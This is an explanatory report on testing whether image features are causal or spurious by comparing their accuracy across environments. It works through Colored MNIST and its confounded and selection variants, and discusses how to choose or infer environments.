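# Using accuracy stability across environments to tell causal image features from spurious ones

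## What the test is for and how it works in outline

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers train it on pictures that people have labeled, and they usually judge it by the share of new pictures it labels correctly. A classifier can do quite well on this measure using only the ground, because most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand. The test compares accuracy across several sets of pictures that differ in how often cows appear on grass and camels on sand, to find out which properties of a picture help determine the label and which merely accompany it.

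The cows and camels come from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a network trained on such pictures fails to recognize cows on a beach. Real systems have failed in this way. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For one photograph of cows by the sea, the top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another the closest label was "mammal".

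More pictures from the same source would not have exposed the problem, because the new cows would have stood on grass too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. A classifier can tell them apart by shape, by location or by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), and testing it on new images of the same kind cannot show which rule it uses. The trained network had learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners.

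This matters because classifiers are often used somewhere other than where their training images came from. In *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on medical images, the accuracy of a chest X-ray classifier trained on children in Guangzhou fell from 97.9% to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. A drop like that can have several causes, but the grass problem is known to occur in medicine. *SHORTKIT-ML*, another 2026 paper, cites classifiers that detected a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it.

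### The terms

The *label* is the answer the classifier must predict. A *candidate feature* is any property of the image that might predict it, such as the animal's shape or the color of the ground. An *environment* is a set of labeled images that share one set of conditions. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives ten countries or successive blocks of time as examples of environments. For photographs, an environment could also be the images from one camera or one hospital.

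A *causal feature* helps determine the label, through a mechanism that users of the test must assume is the same in every environment. In the cow example, a person looks at the animal's shape and labels it "cow". A *spurious feature* predicts the label without helping determine it. Grass predicts "cow" because of where farmers keep cows and where photographers find them, and both can differ between countries.

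Researchers define "causal" and "spurious" in different ways. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition of a "shortcut" feature, a near-synonym of "spurious", and lists competing definitions based on generalization, causal structure and robustness to hostile changes in the input. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, describes the simpler option of calling a correlation causal if it holds in both training and testing, and spurious otherwise. This makes the test correct by definition. If "causal" instead refers to how the label comes about, a stable feature might not be a cause, so the test can be wrong.

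This report uses two measures of performance. *Accuracy* is the share of images for which the classifier's answer matches the label. *Loss* is a penalty based on the probability the classifier gave to the right answer, so it also reflects confidence. Under logarithmic loss, which is commonly used, a classifier that gives "cow" a probability of 0.55 for a picture of a cow receives a penalty of about 0.60. At a probability of 0.99 the penalty is about 0.01, although both answers count as correct. At 0.01 it is about 4.6.

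*Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the images and adjusts the classifier to minimize its average loss (a measure of error) on them. Any feature that lowers this average helps, including grass.

### The procedure

In outline, the test has four steps:

1. Name the candidate features.
2. Obtain two or more environments in which the link between at least one candidate and the label differs in strength.
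3. Measure how accurately each candidate predicts the label in each environment. This takes a *single-feature classifier*, meaning one that receives only that candidate, and its rule has to stay the same from one environment to the next.
4. Compare the results. If a candidate's accuracy is the same everywhere, up to sampling error and a margin set in advance, it has *stable accuracy* and counts as causal. If its accuracy moves, it counts as spurious.

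Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of cows stand in green pasture and another where 90% do. Suppose camels stand on sand in the same proportions, every picture shows either grass or sand, and each country supplies the same number of pictures. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is then right 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. Suppose also that a rule based on shape alone is right 85% of the time in both, because some animals are far away or half hidden.

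| Pictures | Accuracy from background alone | Accuracy from shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| Country with 80% of animals on their usual ground | 80% | 85% |
| Country with 90% of animals on their usual ground | 90% | 85% |
| Both countries pooled | 85% | 85% |

Somebody who saw only the pooled pictures would have no reason to prefer shape to background. But when the two countries are compared, the background's accuracy differs by ten points, while the shape's stays the same. In a third country where only 20% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the background rule would be right 20% of the time, much worse than tossing a coin, while the shape rule would still be right 85% of the time.

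Most datasets offer only the pooled row. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. The shuffling also removed the record of which patterns held from writer to writer, which the test needs.

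The test can mistake a spurious feature for a cause if the environments are too alike. If 80% of the cows in both countries had been on grass, the background's accuracy would also have been stable, and grass would have counted as a cause of the label "cow". Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) make the general point in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that many different sets of variables can pass when all environments are identical. The test can also reject a true cause if the environments differ in the wrong way. Bühlmann requires that a change of environment neither act directly on the label nor alter the mechanism that links the causes to it. If annotators in one country also wrote "cow" for buffalo, the accuracy of shape could change even though shape still determined the label.

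A feature judged "spurious" can still be useful. In Cho's example, birds photographed in a forest usually sit on a branch near the bottom of the frame. When leaves hide most of the bird, the branch is a good clue that a bird is there, and a classifier that didn't use it would do worse in that forest. Indoors, where birds sit in cages, the same clue would mislead the classifier.

### Whether a feature is stable and whether a classifier relies on it

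The procedure tests whether an image feature predicts the label equally well in every environment. People often confuse this property of the images with whether a particular trained classifier relies on the feature. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the shortcut opportunities in a dataset from the way a classifier combines features into a decision. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) also separates the two. It defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target, beyond what the core feature supplies, during training but not after deployment, and it uses "shortcut learning" to describe a predictor that relies on such a feature.

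Image backgrounds can contain information about the label that a classifier hardly uses. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, into nine broad classes such as "dog" and "vehicle". Classifiers trained on the backgrounds alone picked the right class around 40–50% of the time, against 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds carry information about the label. They then trained classifiers on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds. Those classifiers scored about 15% when given only backgrounds, even though the backgrounds still contained the information.

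To measure reliance on backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues kept the object in each picture and replaced the background. Accuracy was lower when the new background came from a random class than when it came from the same class, by 13 to 22 percentage points for classifiers trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for classifiers trained on the whole of ImageNet. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) found that the effect persists in *How Far Is Too Far?*. They pasted objects onto backgrounds increasingly remote from them in meaning, and all 35 models they tested lost accuracy, by roughly 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most remote pairings.

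A network can also learn a feature without relying on it. For example, it can detect cow shapes well and still use the grass to decide whether an image shows a cow. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) found that networks that rely heavily on a spurious feature have often learned the core features well too. Retraining only the last layer, which turns internal features into an answer, was enough to reduce their dependence on backgrounds.

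A drop in a classifier's accuracy on unusual backgrounds does not by itself show that it was relying on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on a benchmark of animal photographs with an "easy" set and a "hard" set meant to show animals in atypical surroundings. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the share attributed to the background was nearly the same in both, at 6.23% and 7.26%. In many of the other errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The exact shares should be treated with some caution because they depend on the paper's own method for locating the regions behind a prediction.

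Beery and colleagues had seen something similar with automatic wildlife cameras. Their classifier's error rate rose from 19% at the locations where it was trained to 41% at new ones. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rate was lower but still more than doubled, from 8% to 20%. A classifier that uses the whole picture can fail for many reasons. The procedure uses single-feature classifiers so that a change in accuracy at least concerns a known feature.

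### Where the idea comes from

The observation behind the test comes from economics. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) asked why relations that fit one set of economic data often fail in the next. He gave the example of a car driven on a flat, dry road. A driver could find a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed, and it would be good enough for driving. But it would not explain how the engine works, and it might fail as soon as any working part changed, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo called this ability to hold under change autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch, and measured it by the range of structural changes a relation would survive.

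He also saw a problem that the image test shares. Autonomy concerns how a relation would hold up under every change that could happen, but actual data reflect only some of those changes. A relation with little autonomy can therefore look permanent until something disturbs it.

Haavelmo reasoned from causes to stability. According to Bühlmann, researchers did not seriously consider reasoning from stability to causes until his own work with Peters and Meinshausen some seventy years later. He suggests that the change came because large modern datasets make it much easier to check whether a relation is stable. Peters and colleagues turned the idea into a statistical test, invariant causal prediction, which limits the probability of wrongly declaring something a cause. Their condition, *invariance*, is that the whole distribution of the outcome, given its causes, must be the same in every environment.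 This is stricter than stable accuracy, although their abstract uses the phrase "invariance in their predictive accuracy". For a classifier, the condition means that the probability of each label, given the feature, must not change.

Their method works with variables that are already meaningful, such as the activity of a gene. A photograph consists of pixels, and no single pixel causes the label "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimization, which trains a network to find stable features itself. To test it, they made Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which color predicts the label more strongly in some environments than in others.

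## Colored digits worked by hand

Colored MNIST is a good worked example because its creators chose how the label depends on the digit and how the color depends on the label. We therefore know before running the test that shape is causal and color is spurious. The dataset is also simple enough that we can calculate each feature's accuracy by hand before training a network.

### The recipe

Arjovsky and colleagues start from the grayscale digits of MNIST and treat each image as follows:

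1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the classifier must predict.
3. Pick the color that goes with the final label (green for 0, red for 1), then switch to the other color with a probability equal to the color flip rate.
4. Paint the digit in that color.

The color flip rate is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Everything else about how the data is generated is the same in all three. An image of a 7 has a preliminary label of 1, and its final label is also 1 75% of the time. When the final label is 1, the digit is red 80% of the time in the first environment, 90% in the second and only 10% in the test environment, where most digits have the color associated with the wrong label.

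In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) reran the experiment. They split 50,000 digits at random between the two training environments and kept another 10,000 for the test environment. They shrank each image to 14 by 14 pixels and gave the network two grids of that size, one for red and one for green, with the digit in only one of them. A network only has to detect which grid contains ink to identify the color, but it has to tell ten handwritten digits apart to identify the shape.

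The label noise in step 2 makes it possible for color to predict the label better than shape does. Somebody who read every digit perfectly would still get only 75% of the labels right, because a quarter of the labels no longer match the digit. Color can exceed 75% because step 3 starts from the final label, after the noise. If color had depended on the preliminary label instead, with a color flip rate of p, it would have matched the final label in 0.75 × (1 − p) + 0.25 × p of the images (either neither flip happens, or both happen and cancel out). That is 65% and 70% in the two training environments. Color would then have been a weaker clue than shape, and ordinary training would have been much less likely to rely on it.

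Shape is causal here because the first two steps compute the label from the digit. Color is an effect of the label. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which uses a version of the dataset with 5,000 images per environment, describes this structure as "anti-causal".

Some researchers change the number of environments. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) keeps the 25% label noise but uses one training environment with a color flip rate of 0.1 and one test environment with a rate of 0.9. This setup can show that a classifier fails when the colors reverse, but the stability test can't be run on the training images alone because they all come from one environment.

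### Two bits in place of an image

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) replace each image with two bits. The shape bit is 1 if the digit is 5 to 9, and the color bit is 1 if the digit is red. Because the bits leave out the handwriting, the results apply to a classifier that reads every digit correctly. They also assume the two labels are equally common, which is nearly true of MNIST.

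The shape bit differs from the label in 25% of images, and the color bit differs from the label in a fraction p of images, called the color flip rate. The two differences come from separate random draws, so they are independent. These facts determine the accuracy of any rule.

A rule that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every environment, because label noise flips 25% of the labels. A rule that uses only color is right for a fraction 1 − p of images. A rule that always gives the same answer is right half the time.

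Rules can also combine the two bits, for example by predicting 1 only if both bits are 1. When the label is 1, this rule is right if both bits match the label, which happens with probability 0.75 × (1 − p). When the label is 0, it is wrong only if both bits differ from the label, so it is right with probability 1 − 0.25 × p. The two labels are equally common, so the rule's accuracy is the average of the two probabilities, 0.875 − p/2, or 1 minus the mean of the two flip rates, 0.25 and p.

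| Rule | Color flip rate 0.2 (training) | Color flip rate 0.1 (training) | Color flip rate 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Color only | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Always the same answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Predict 1 only if both bits are 1 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 42.5% |

Color beats shape by 5 points in the first training environment and by 15 points in the second. A developer with data from either environment would choose color, as would one who pooled the data, where color is right 85% of the time. But color's accuracy changes by 10 points between the environments, while shape's stays the same. The two training environments are therefore enough to identify color as spurious, even though it is the better predictor in both, and the test environment confirms this.

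The third row of the table shows that stable accuracy is not enough to identify a causal feature, because a constant guess is perfectly stable and uses no feature. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same observation about a numerical example, in which a prediction that uses no features is invariant but has little predictive power. So a candidate should count as causal only if its accuracy is stable and higher than that of a constant guess.

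With that condition added, shape is the only good choice. A rule predicts 0 or 1 for each of the four combinations of bits, so there are 16 possible rules. Six of them have the same accuracy in all three environments. Two of the six always make the same guess, and two compare the bits with each other (predicting 1 if they match, or 1 if they differ). These four are right 50% of the time. The last two are the shape rule, which is right 75% of the time, and its reverse, which is right 25% of the time. The accuracy of the other ten rules depends on the color flip rate.

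The two-bit model also implies that ordinary training, which minimizes average loss, should produce a classifier that always predicts the label indicated by color. In the pooled training images, the color flip rate averages 15%, and shape and color indicate different labels in 32.5% of the images. Shape is right and color wrong in 11.25% (0.75 × 0.15), while color is right and shape wrong in 21.25% (0.25 × 0.85). Color is therefore right about 65% of the time when the two conflict. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. The classifier will be very confident when the bits agree and less confident when they conflict.

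Kamath and colleagues calculate that such a classifier mislabels 90% of images once the colors reverse. They code the labels as −1 and 1 and measure loss as half the squared difference between the prediction and the label. In the test environment, the ordinary classifier has a very high loss, 0.985, because it is often confident when it is wrong. A classifier that always predicts 0, halfway between the labels, has a loss of 0.5, and the best classifier that uses only shape has a loss of 0.375.

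Kamath and colleagues draw the label first and derive both bits from it, whereas the original procedure begins with the digit. They point out that the two orders are equivalent, since each combination of shape, color and label occurs equally often under both. We therefore cannot tell from the accuracies in the table whether shape determines the label or the label determines shape, and we know the answer here only because we know how the data were generated.

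Whether a feature is spurious also depends on what the classifier has to predict. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022) note in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* that if the task were to predict color, digit shape would be the spurious feature. The test gives the same result, because the shape bit matches the color bit in 65%, 70% and 30% of images in the three environments, which makes shape an unstable predictor of color.

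### What trained networks do with the images

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the actual images. They trained one on the colored digits in the ordinary way. They gave another the same digits in grayscale, so shape was the only feature it could use. Choe and colleagues repeated both experiments, and each team averaged its results over ten runs.

| Network | Images | Two-bit model | Arjovsky and colleagues | Choe and colleagues |
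|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, colored digits | Training environments | 85% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Ordinary training, colored digits | Test environment | 10% | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| Grayscale digits | Training environments | 75% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| Grayscale digits | Test environment | 75% | 73.0% | 71.6% |

The pattern of results matches the two-bit model. The ordinary network does very well on the training images and much worse than chance when the colors reverse, while the grayscale network performs about equally well on both. But every number differs a little from the model's ideal value, for several reasons.

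The grayscale network falls short of 75% on the test images partly because it misreads some digits. If it puts a share r of the digits in the wrong group, its accuracy drops to 75% minus half of r, because a misread digit counts as correct when its label was also flipped. An accuracy of 73.0% corresponds to misreading about 4% of the digits. Label noise seems to make the network misread more digits. When Choe and colleagues trained a grayscale network without label noise, it got 97.9% of the test labels right. A network that read digits that well would score about 74% on noisy labels, but their network trained on noisy labels scored only 71.6%.

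The training accuracies are too high for a different reason. No rule based on shape alone should get more than 75% of the labels right, yet the grayscale network in the rerun reached 76.6%. With 50,000 images, an excess of 1.6 points is far too large to be luck. The network most likely memorized some individual images along with their flipped labels. This would raise its training accuracy because both teams measured that accuracy on the same images they had used for training. Choe and colleagues kept this procedure so that their results would be comparable with the original ones.

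They did set aside separate data in a similar experiment on film reviews, where a period or an exclamation mark at the end of a sentence took the place of color. Predicting from punctuation alone would have been right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments. On sentences it had not seen, a classifier trained in the ordinary way scored 71.2% and 81.8%, both below those rates, so the excess did not appear. The stability test should likewise use images the classifier has not seen, because memorization can raise accuracy in one environment more than in another.

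Memorization may also help explain why the ordinary network got 17.1% of the test images right when the two-bit model predicts 10%. A network that has learned details of particular images will not follow color every time. In the test environment, shape is right and color wrong in 67.5% of images, and color is right and shape wrong in 2.5%. If the network followed shape in a random share of these conflicts, each 1% of them would add about 0.65 points to its accuracy, so it would need to follow shape in about 11% to reach 17.1%. Following shape this often would slightly lower its accuracy on new images from the training environments, from 85% to about 84%. The 87.4% on the training images would then include more than three points of memorization. This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that the network reads every digit correctly.

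*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) supports this explanation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best accuracy on images held out from the training environments, a selection rule that penalizes memorization. Ordinary training then scored 10.0% on the reversed colors, the accuracy the two-bit model predicts.

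They also trained on other pairs of environments. When the environment with a flip rate of 0.1 is left out, the network trains on flip rates of 0.2 and 0.9. Color then matches the label in only 45% of the pooled images, so it is almost useless and the network should use shape. When the environment with a flip rate of 0.2 is left out, color matches the label exactly half the time. The two-bit model predicts 75% accuracy on the missing environment in both cases, and the networks scored 72.7% and 73.2%. So networks trained in the ordinary way do learn to use shape when the pooled colors are uninformative.

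The score on reversed colors depends a lot on the details of training. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using the test environment, ordinary training scored 30.0% there instead of 10.0%. Kamath and colleagues report that the settings behind the original 17.1% were arbitrary. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, which used fewer images, the average was 27.2%, with a spread of 11.3 points. All of these averages are well below the 50% that a constant guess scores and far below what shape alone achieves.

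*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) examined how a network with ordinary training represents the images internally. The representations formed two separate clusters, one for each color, which suggests that the network relied almost entirely on color.

The two-bit model can, however, underestimate how much a real network uses color. Choe and colleagues raised the color flip rates in training to 0.45 and 0.35, so that color alone was right only 55% and 65% of the time. A classifier that read digits perfectly would always have followed shape, now the better clue, and scored 75% on the reversed colors. The trained network scored 61.6%, ten points less than the grayscale network, so color can lower accuracy even when shape predicts the label better. One plausible reason is that the network still relies on color when a digit is hard to read.

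These published figures are not quite a stability test, because the training accuracies combine the two training environments. Completing the test for shape would require measuring the grayscale network's accuracy on new images from each environment separately. Color can be tested without a network, by counting how often red goes with label 1 and green with label 0 in each environment.

### When color follows the label noise

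Testing each feature separately has been enough so far, but a variant of the dataset shows that this can go wrong. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) changes how color becomes linked to the label but keeps the three rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9.

In the confounded variant, the label still comes from the digit with 25% noise, but the color now depends on whether the noise flipped the label, not on the label itself. The color bit starts as 1 if the label was flipped and 0 if it was not, and is then flipped with a probability p that differs between environments. The noise is a confounder because it is a common cause of the label and the color.

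Something similar could happen with real images if one annotator made many mistakes and that annotator's images also had a colored border. The border would be a hint that an image's label is wrong, but it would not indicate what the image shows.

In this variant, color alone doesn't help predict the label. At a rate of 0.2, the color bit is 1 in 35% of images. This includes 20% where the label was flipped and the color bit correctly marks the flip (0.25 × 0.8), and 15% where the label was not flipped but the color bit is still 1 (0.75 × 0.2). Because labels are flipped from 0 to 1 as often as from 1 to 0, the share is 35% among both images labeled 0 and images labeled 1. The same reasoning applies at the other two rates, so every rule based on color alone is right exactly 50% of the time in all three environments.

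Ahuja and colleagues calculate that the color bit is 0 in 65%, 70% and 30% of images labeled 1, at rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. The percentages are the same for images labeled 0, so color does not predict the label within any of these environments. This is easy to miss in the paper because the percentages change so much between environments that color looks like an unstable predictor. To find out whether a feature predicts the label, one has to compare how often it occurs under each label within the same environment.

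Shape and color together are very informative. If the color bit is 0, the label was probably not flipped, so the best answer is the one the shape indicates. If the color bit is 1, the label probably was flipped, so the best answer is the opposite. The classifier should therefore give different answers for a green 7 and a red 7, and for a green 2 and a red 2. This rule is right whenever the color bit correctly shows whether the label was flipped, so its accuracy is 1 − p, which is 80%, 90% and 10% in the three environments.

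Testing the features one at a time would not reveal that their combination is unstable. Shape alone has a stable accuracy of 75%, and color alone has a stable accuracy of 50%, so the four-step procedure by itself would wrongly count color as causal. Requiring a feature to beat a constant guess prevents that mistake, but the developer might then conclude that color is irrelevant and can safely stay in the images, even though a network that receives both features can still learn the unstable combination.

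This is roughly what happened in the experiments by Ahuja and colleagues. Networks trained in the ordinary way on 60,000 images got 67.6% of the test labels wrong, although using shape alone would have led to an error of about 25%. The error was 65.2% with only 1,000 training images, so more data did not help. The full combination would produce a 90% error, so the networks probably learned it only in part.

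The candidates therefore need to be tested together as well as one at a time, using the same procedure. In the confounded variant, this would show that the accuracy of shape and color together rises from 80% to 90% between the two training environments, which reveals the problem before the colors reverse.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of candidate features. Two features have three combinations (counting each feature alone), and ten have 1,023. Arjovsky and colleagues raise the same objection to the method of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, whose workload grows exponentially with the number of variables. A faster option is to test each feature alone and then all of them together. This catches the confounded colors, but with more candidates it could miss a small unstable combination if the classifier that receives all the features makes little use of it.

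Color alone is right exactly 50% of the time only if both digit groups are equally common. If 60% of the digits were 5 to 9, flipped labels would be more common among images labeled 0 than among those labeled 1, and color would help predict the label. Ahuja and colleagues also made a hybrid dataset, in which color follows the label in 80% of images and the noise in the other 20%. Color alone is then right 74%, 82% and 18% of the time at rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, so the single-feature test detects it again. The test misses color only when color follows the noise in every image.

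### When selection links color to the label

Selecting which images to keep can also create a link between color and label. In another variant by Ahuja and colleagues, there is no label noise and each digit gets a random color. The researchers then keep an image with probability 1 − p if its color matches its label, and with probability p if it does not.

Suppose the researchers start with 10,000 images, about 5,000 of which have a color that matches the label. At a rate of 0.2, they keep 4,000 of those and 1,000 of the rest, so color matches the label in 80% of the kept images. Across the three environments, color alone is right 80%, 90% and 10% of the time, as in the original dataset. Selection like this could explain the cows on grass in the opening example, if photographers preferred to photograph cows in pastures.

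Because the labels have no noise, a classifier that uses only shape and reads the digits perfectly is right 100% of the time in all three environments. A classifier that receives the whole image can match this by ignoring color. The whole image can therefore predict the label with stable accuracy, even though it includes color, which is an unstable predictor.

The table compares accuracies on the three datasets, at color flip rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. The accuracies for shape and color together are from the best rule for the two training environments.

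| Dataset | Shape alone | Color alone | Shape and color together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75 / 75 / 75% | 80 / 90 / 10% | 80 / 90 / 10% |
| Confounded | 75 / 75 / 75% | 50 / 50 / 50% | 80 / 90 / 10% |
| Selection | 100 / 100 / 100% | 80 / 90 / 10% | 100 / 100 / 100% |

The bottom row shows that a combination of features can have stable accuracy even if one of them is spurious, so we can't conclude from the last column that color is causal. In this example, shape alone does just as well as shape and color together, so color adds nothing and can be dropped from the set.

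Ordinary training does much less harm in this dataset if there is enough data. With 1,000 training images, the network of Ahuja and colleagues got 47.3% of the test labels wrong, which suggests that it was still using color heavily. The error fell to 23.9% with 5,000 images, 15.8% with 10,000 and 8.2% with 60,000. In the original dataset, the error was still 72.0% with 60,000 images. More images of the same kind help a network read digits better, but in the original dataset color would predict the label better than even a perfectly read digit.

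Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that many collections of photographs resemble the selection variant in this respect. Of the seven datasets they studied, they single out only Colored MNIST as one where the environment changes how images relate to labels. In the others, the environment changes which images appear, but probably not the correct label for a given image.

Predictions in the selection variant are stable because the labels have no noise, not because of the selection itself. When shape fully determines the label, a digit from 5 to 9 in the color that goes with label 0 certainly has label 1, whatever the color flip rate. If 1% of labels were wrong before the selection, the probability of label 1 for such a digit would be 96.1%, 91.7% and 99.9% at flip rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. With 25% of labels wrong, it would be 43%, 25% and 96%, exactly as in the original dataset. At that level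 of noise, selecting images by color and painting them according to the label produce the same data, so comparing accuracies could not distinguish the two.

Without label noise, the original recipe produces the same mixture of images as the selection variant. Choe and colleagues ran this noise-free version, and ordinary training got 92.7% of the test labels right, close to the 91.8% that Ahuja and colleagues obtained by selection with 60,000 images. The grayscale network scored 97.9%, so color lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about five points even though shape completely determined the label.

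## Choosing environments in which the correlation changes

Colored MNIST uses constructed environments, but people working with real photographs have to decide which images to group together. A poor grouping can let a spurious feature pass the stability test, and one kind of grouping makes the causal feature fail and the spurious one pass.

### What may change and what must stay fixed

Arjovsky and colleagues state the conditions using *structural equations*. Each equation shows how one variable arises from its direct causes and some random noise. Their example has three numerical variables:

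- X₁ ← Gaussian(0, σ²)
- Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ²)
- X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

Y is the quantity to predict, X₁ is its cause and X₂ is its effect. Gaussian(0, σ²) means a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ².

Replacing one or more of these equations gives a new environment. The new equations for X₁ and X₂ can be almost anything, including one that fixes X₂ at a million, as long as no variable becomes its own cause through a loop. The equation for Y can change only if the average of Y for any given values of its causes stays the same and the variance of its noise stays within a finite range.

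Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ is X₁ itself in both. The best linear prediction from X₂ is about 0.952X₂ in the first and 0.976X₂ in the second, so only the cause gives the same rule in both environments. But the average squared error of the causal rule rises from 10 to 20, because Y is noisier in the second environment.

A test that compares accuracies therefore needs the stricter condition of Peters and colleagues, that the noise in Y has the same distribution in every environment. For a label that is either 0 or 1, the two conditions are nearly equivalent, because the average label is the probability of a 1. If the label noise in Colored MNIST fell from 25% to 10%, the average label for digits from 5 to 9 would rise from 0.75 to 0.90, which would break both conditions.

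Under the stricter condition, it takes only a few lines to show that causes keep their predictive relation to the label. Write the label as Y = g(C, N), where C stands for all of its direct causes and N for noise that is independent of them. Then, for any value c of the causes:

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = P(g(c, N) = 1 | C = c) = P(g(c, N) = 1)

The first step inserts the known value of C. The second drops the condition because C and N are independent. The result depends only on g and the distribution of N, and a valid environment changes neither. In Colored MNIST, C is the digit group and N is the random label flip, so a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with a probability of 75% in every environment. For color, the corresponding probability is 1 minus the color flip rate, which differs between environments.

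The argument requires C to contain every direct cause. Peters and colleagues warn that the relation may not hold if C omits some direct causes or contains indirect causes in their place. Suppose annotators mislabel blurred photographs more often than sharp ones. Blur is then also a cause of the label, and shape alone will predict the label less well in environments with more blurred photographs.

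A valid environment can also change how often each feature occurs. For example, it can contain more 7s than usual. Shape still predicts the label with 75% accuracy there because the label noise is the same for every digit. If annotators mislabeled some digits more often than others, the accuracy could change even though the relation between shape and label stayed the same.

### Making environments or finding them

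Researchers can make environments by setting a feature themselves, as with color in Colored MNIST. They then know what changed and that the label still depends on its causes in the same way. They can do something similar with photographs. The Waterbirds dataset combines 4,795 pictures of birds with separate pictures of land and water, which let researchers choose how often a waterbird appears on water. However, this method only tests features that somebody thought to vary.

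The alternative is to use differences that already exist in the data, such as the place, camera, hospital or year. Peters and colleagues designed their method mainly for this situation. Users don't need to know what differs between two environments, but they must assume that the difference doesn't change how the label depends on its causes. Two hospitals that use different scanners can meet this assumption, but they might also diagnose the same disease by different criteria, which would violate it.

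Such records are often plentiful. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) mention the device that took a medical image and the hospital or department it came from, but add that it is unclear how best to turn these records into environments.

Mixing images between environments weakens the test but doesn't bias it against the causal feature. Suppose 30% of the images in each Colored MNIST training environment belong to the other environment. The color flip rates become 0.17 and 0.13 instead of 0.2 and 0.1, and the gap in color's accuracy shrinks from 10 points to 4, while shape's accuracy stays at 75%. If the images are mixed completely at random, the gap disappears and color passes the test.

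A computer can also search for a useful division based on place or time. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) trains a function that assigns each image to one of several environments using only this extra information, such as the latitude and longitude of a satellite image. Training favors the division in which separate classifiers for each environment most outperform a shared one, since a large advantage means that some feature's link to the label differs between environments. Because the function receives neither the image nor the label, it can't sort images by whether a feature matches the label, unless place or time reveals that.

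### Inferring environments from a classifier's mistakes

Many datasets come without any record of where the images came from. Creager and colleagues propose a way to infer environments from the images and labels alone:

1. Train a reference classifier in the ordinary way on the pooled images.
2. Keep it fixed, and search for the division into two environments that most changes the relation between its outputs and the labels.
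3. Train a new classifier whose relation to the label stays the same across the two.

On Colored MNIST, the reference classifier relies almost entirely on color, so its performance differs most between environments when one contains the images whose color matches the label and the other contains the rest. A classifier trained on inferred environments got 68.4% of the labels right when the correlation between color and label was reversed, compared with 65.5% for one trained on the original environments and 13.8% for ordinary training. The inferred environments can do better than the original ones because they make the change in how accurately color predicts the label as large as possible.

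The method also helped on Waterbirds, where only 56 training images show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 60.3% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, and training with inferred environments raised this to 78.7%. Average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%.

The method depends on the reference classifier using the spurious feature. Colored MNIST can illustrate what happens when it doesn't. In 10,000 pooled training images with an average color flip rate of 15%, shape and color both match the label in 6,375, only shape matches in 1,125, only color matches in 2,125, and neither matches in 375.

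Shape matches the label in 75% of the images in which color matches (6,375 of 8,500) and in 75% of those in which color doesn't (1,125 of 1,500). Likewise, color matches the label in 85% of the images whether shape matches (6,375 of 7,500) or not (2,125 of 2,500).

| Basis for dividing the images | Accuracy of color | Accuracy of shape |
|---|---|---|
| Original environments | 80% / 90% | 75% / 75% |
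| Chance | 85% / 85% | 75% / 75% |
| Whether color matches the label | 100% / 0% | 75% / 75% |
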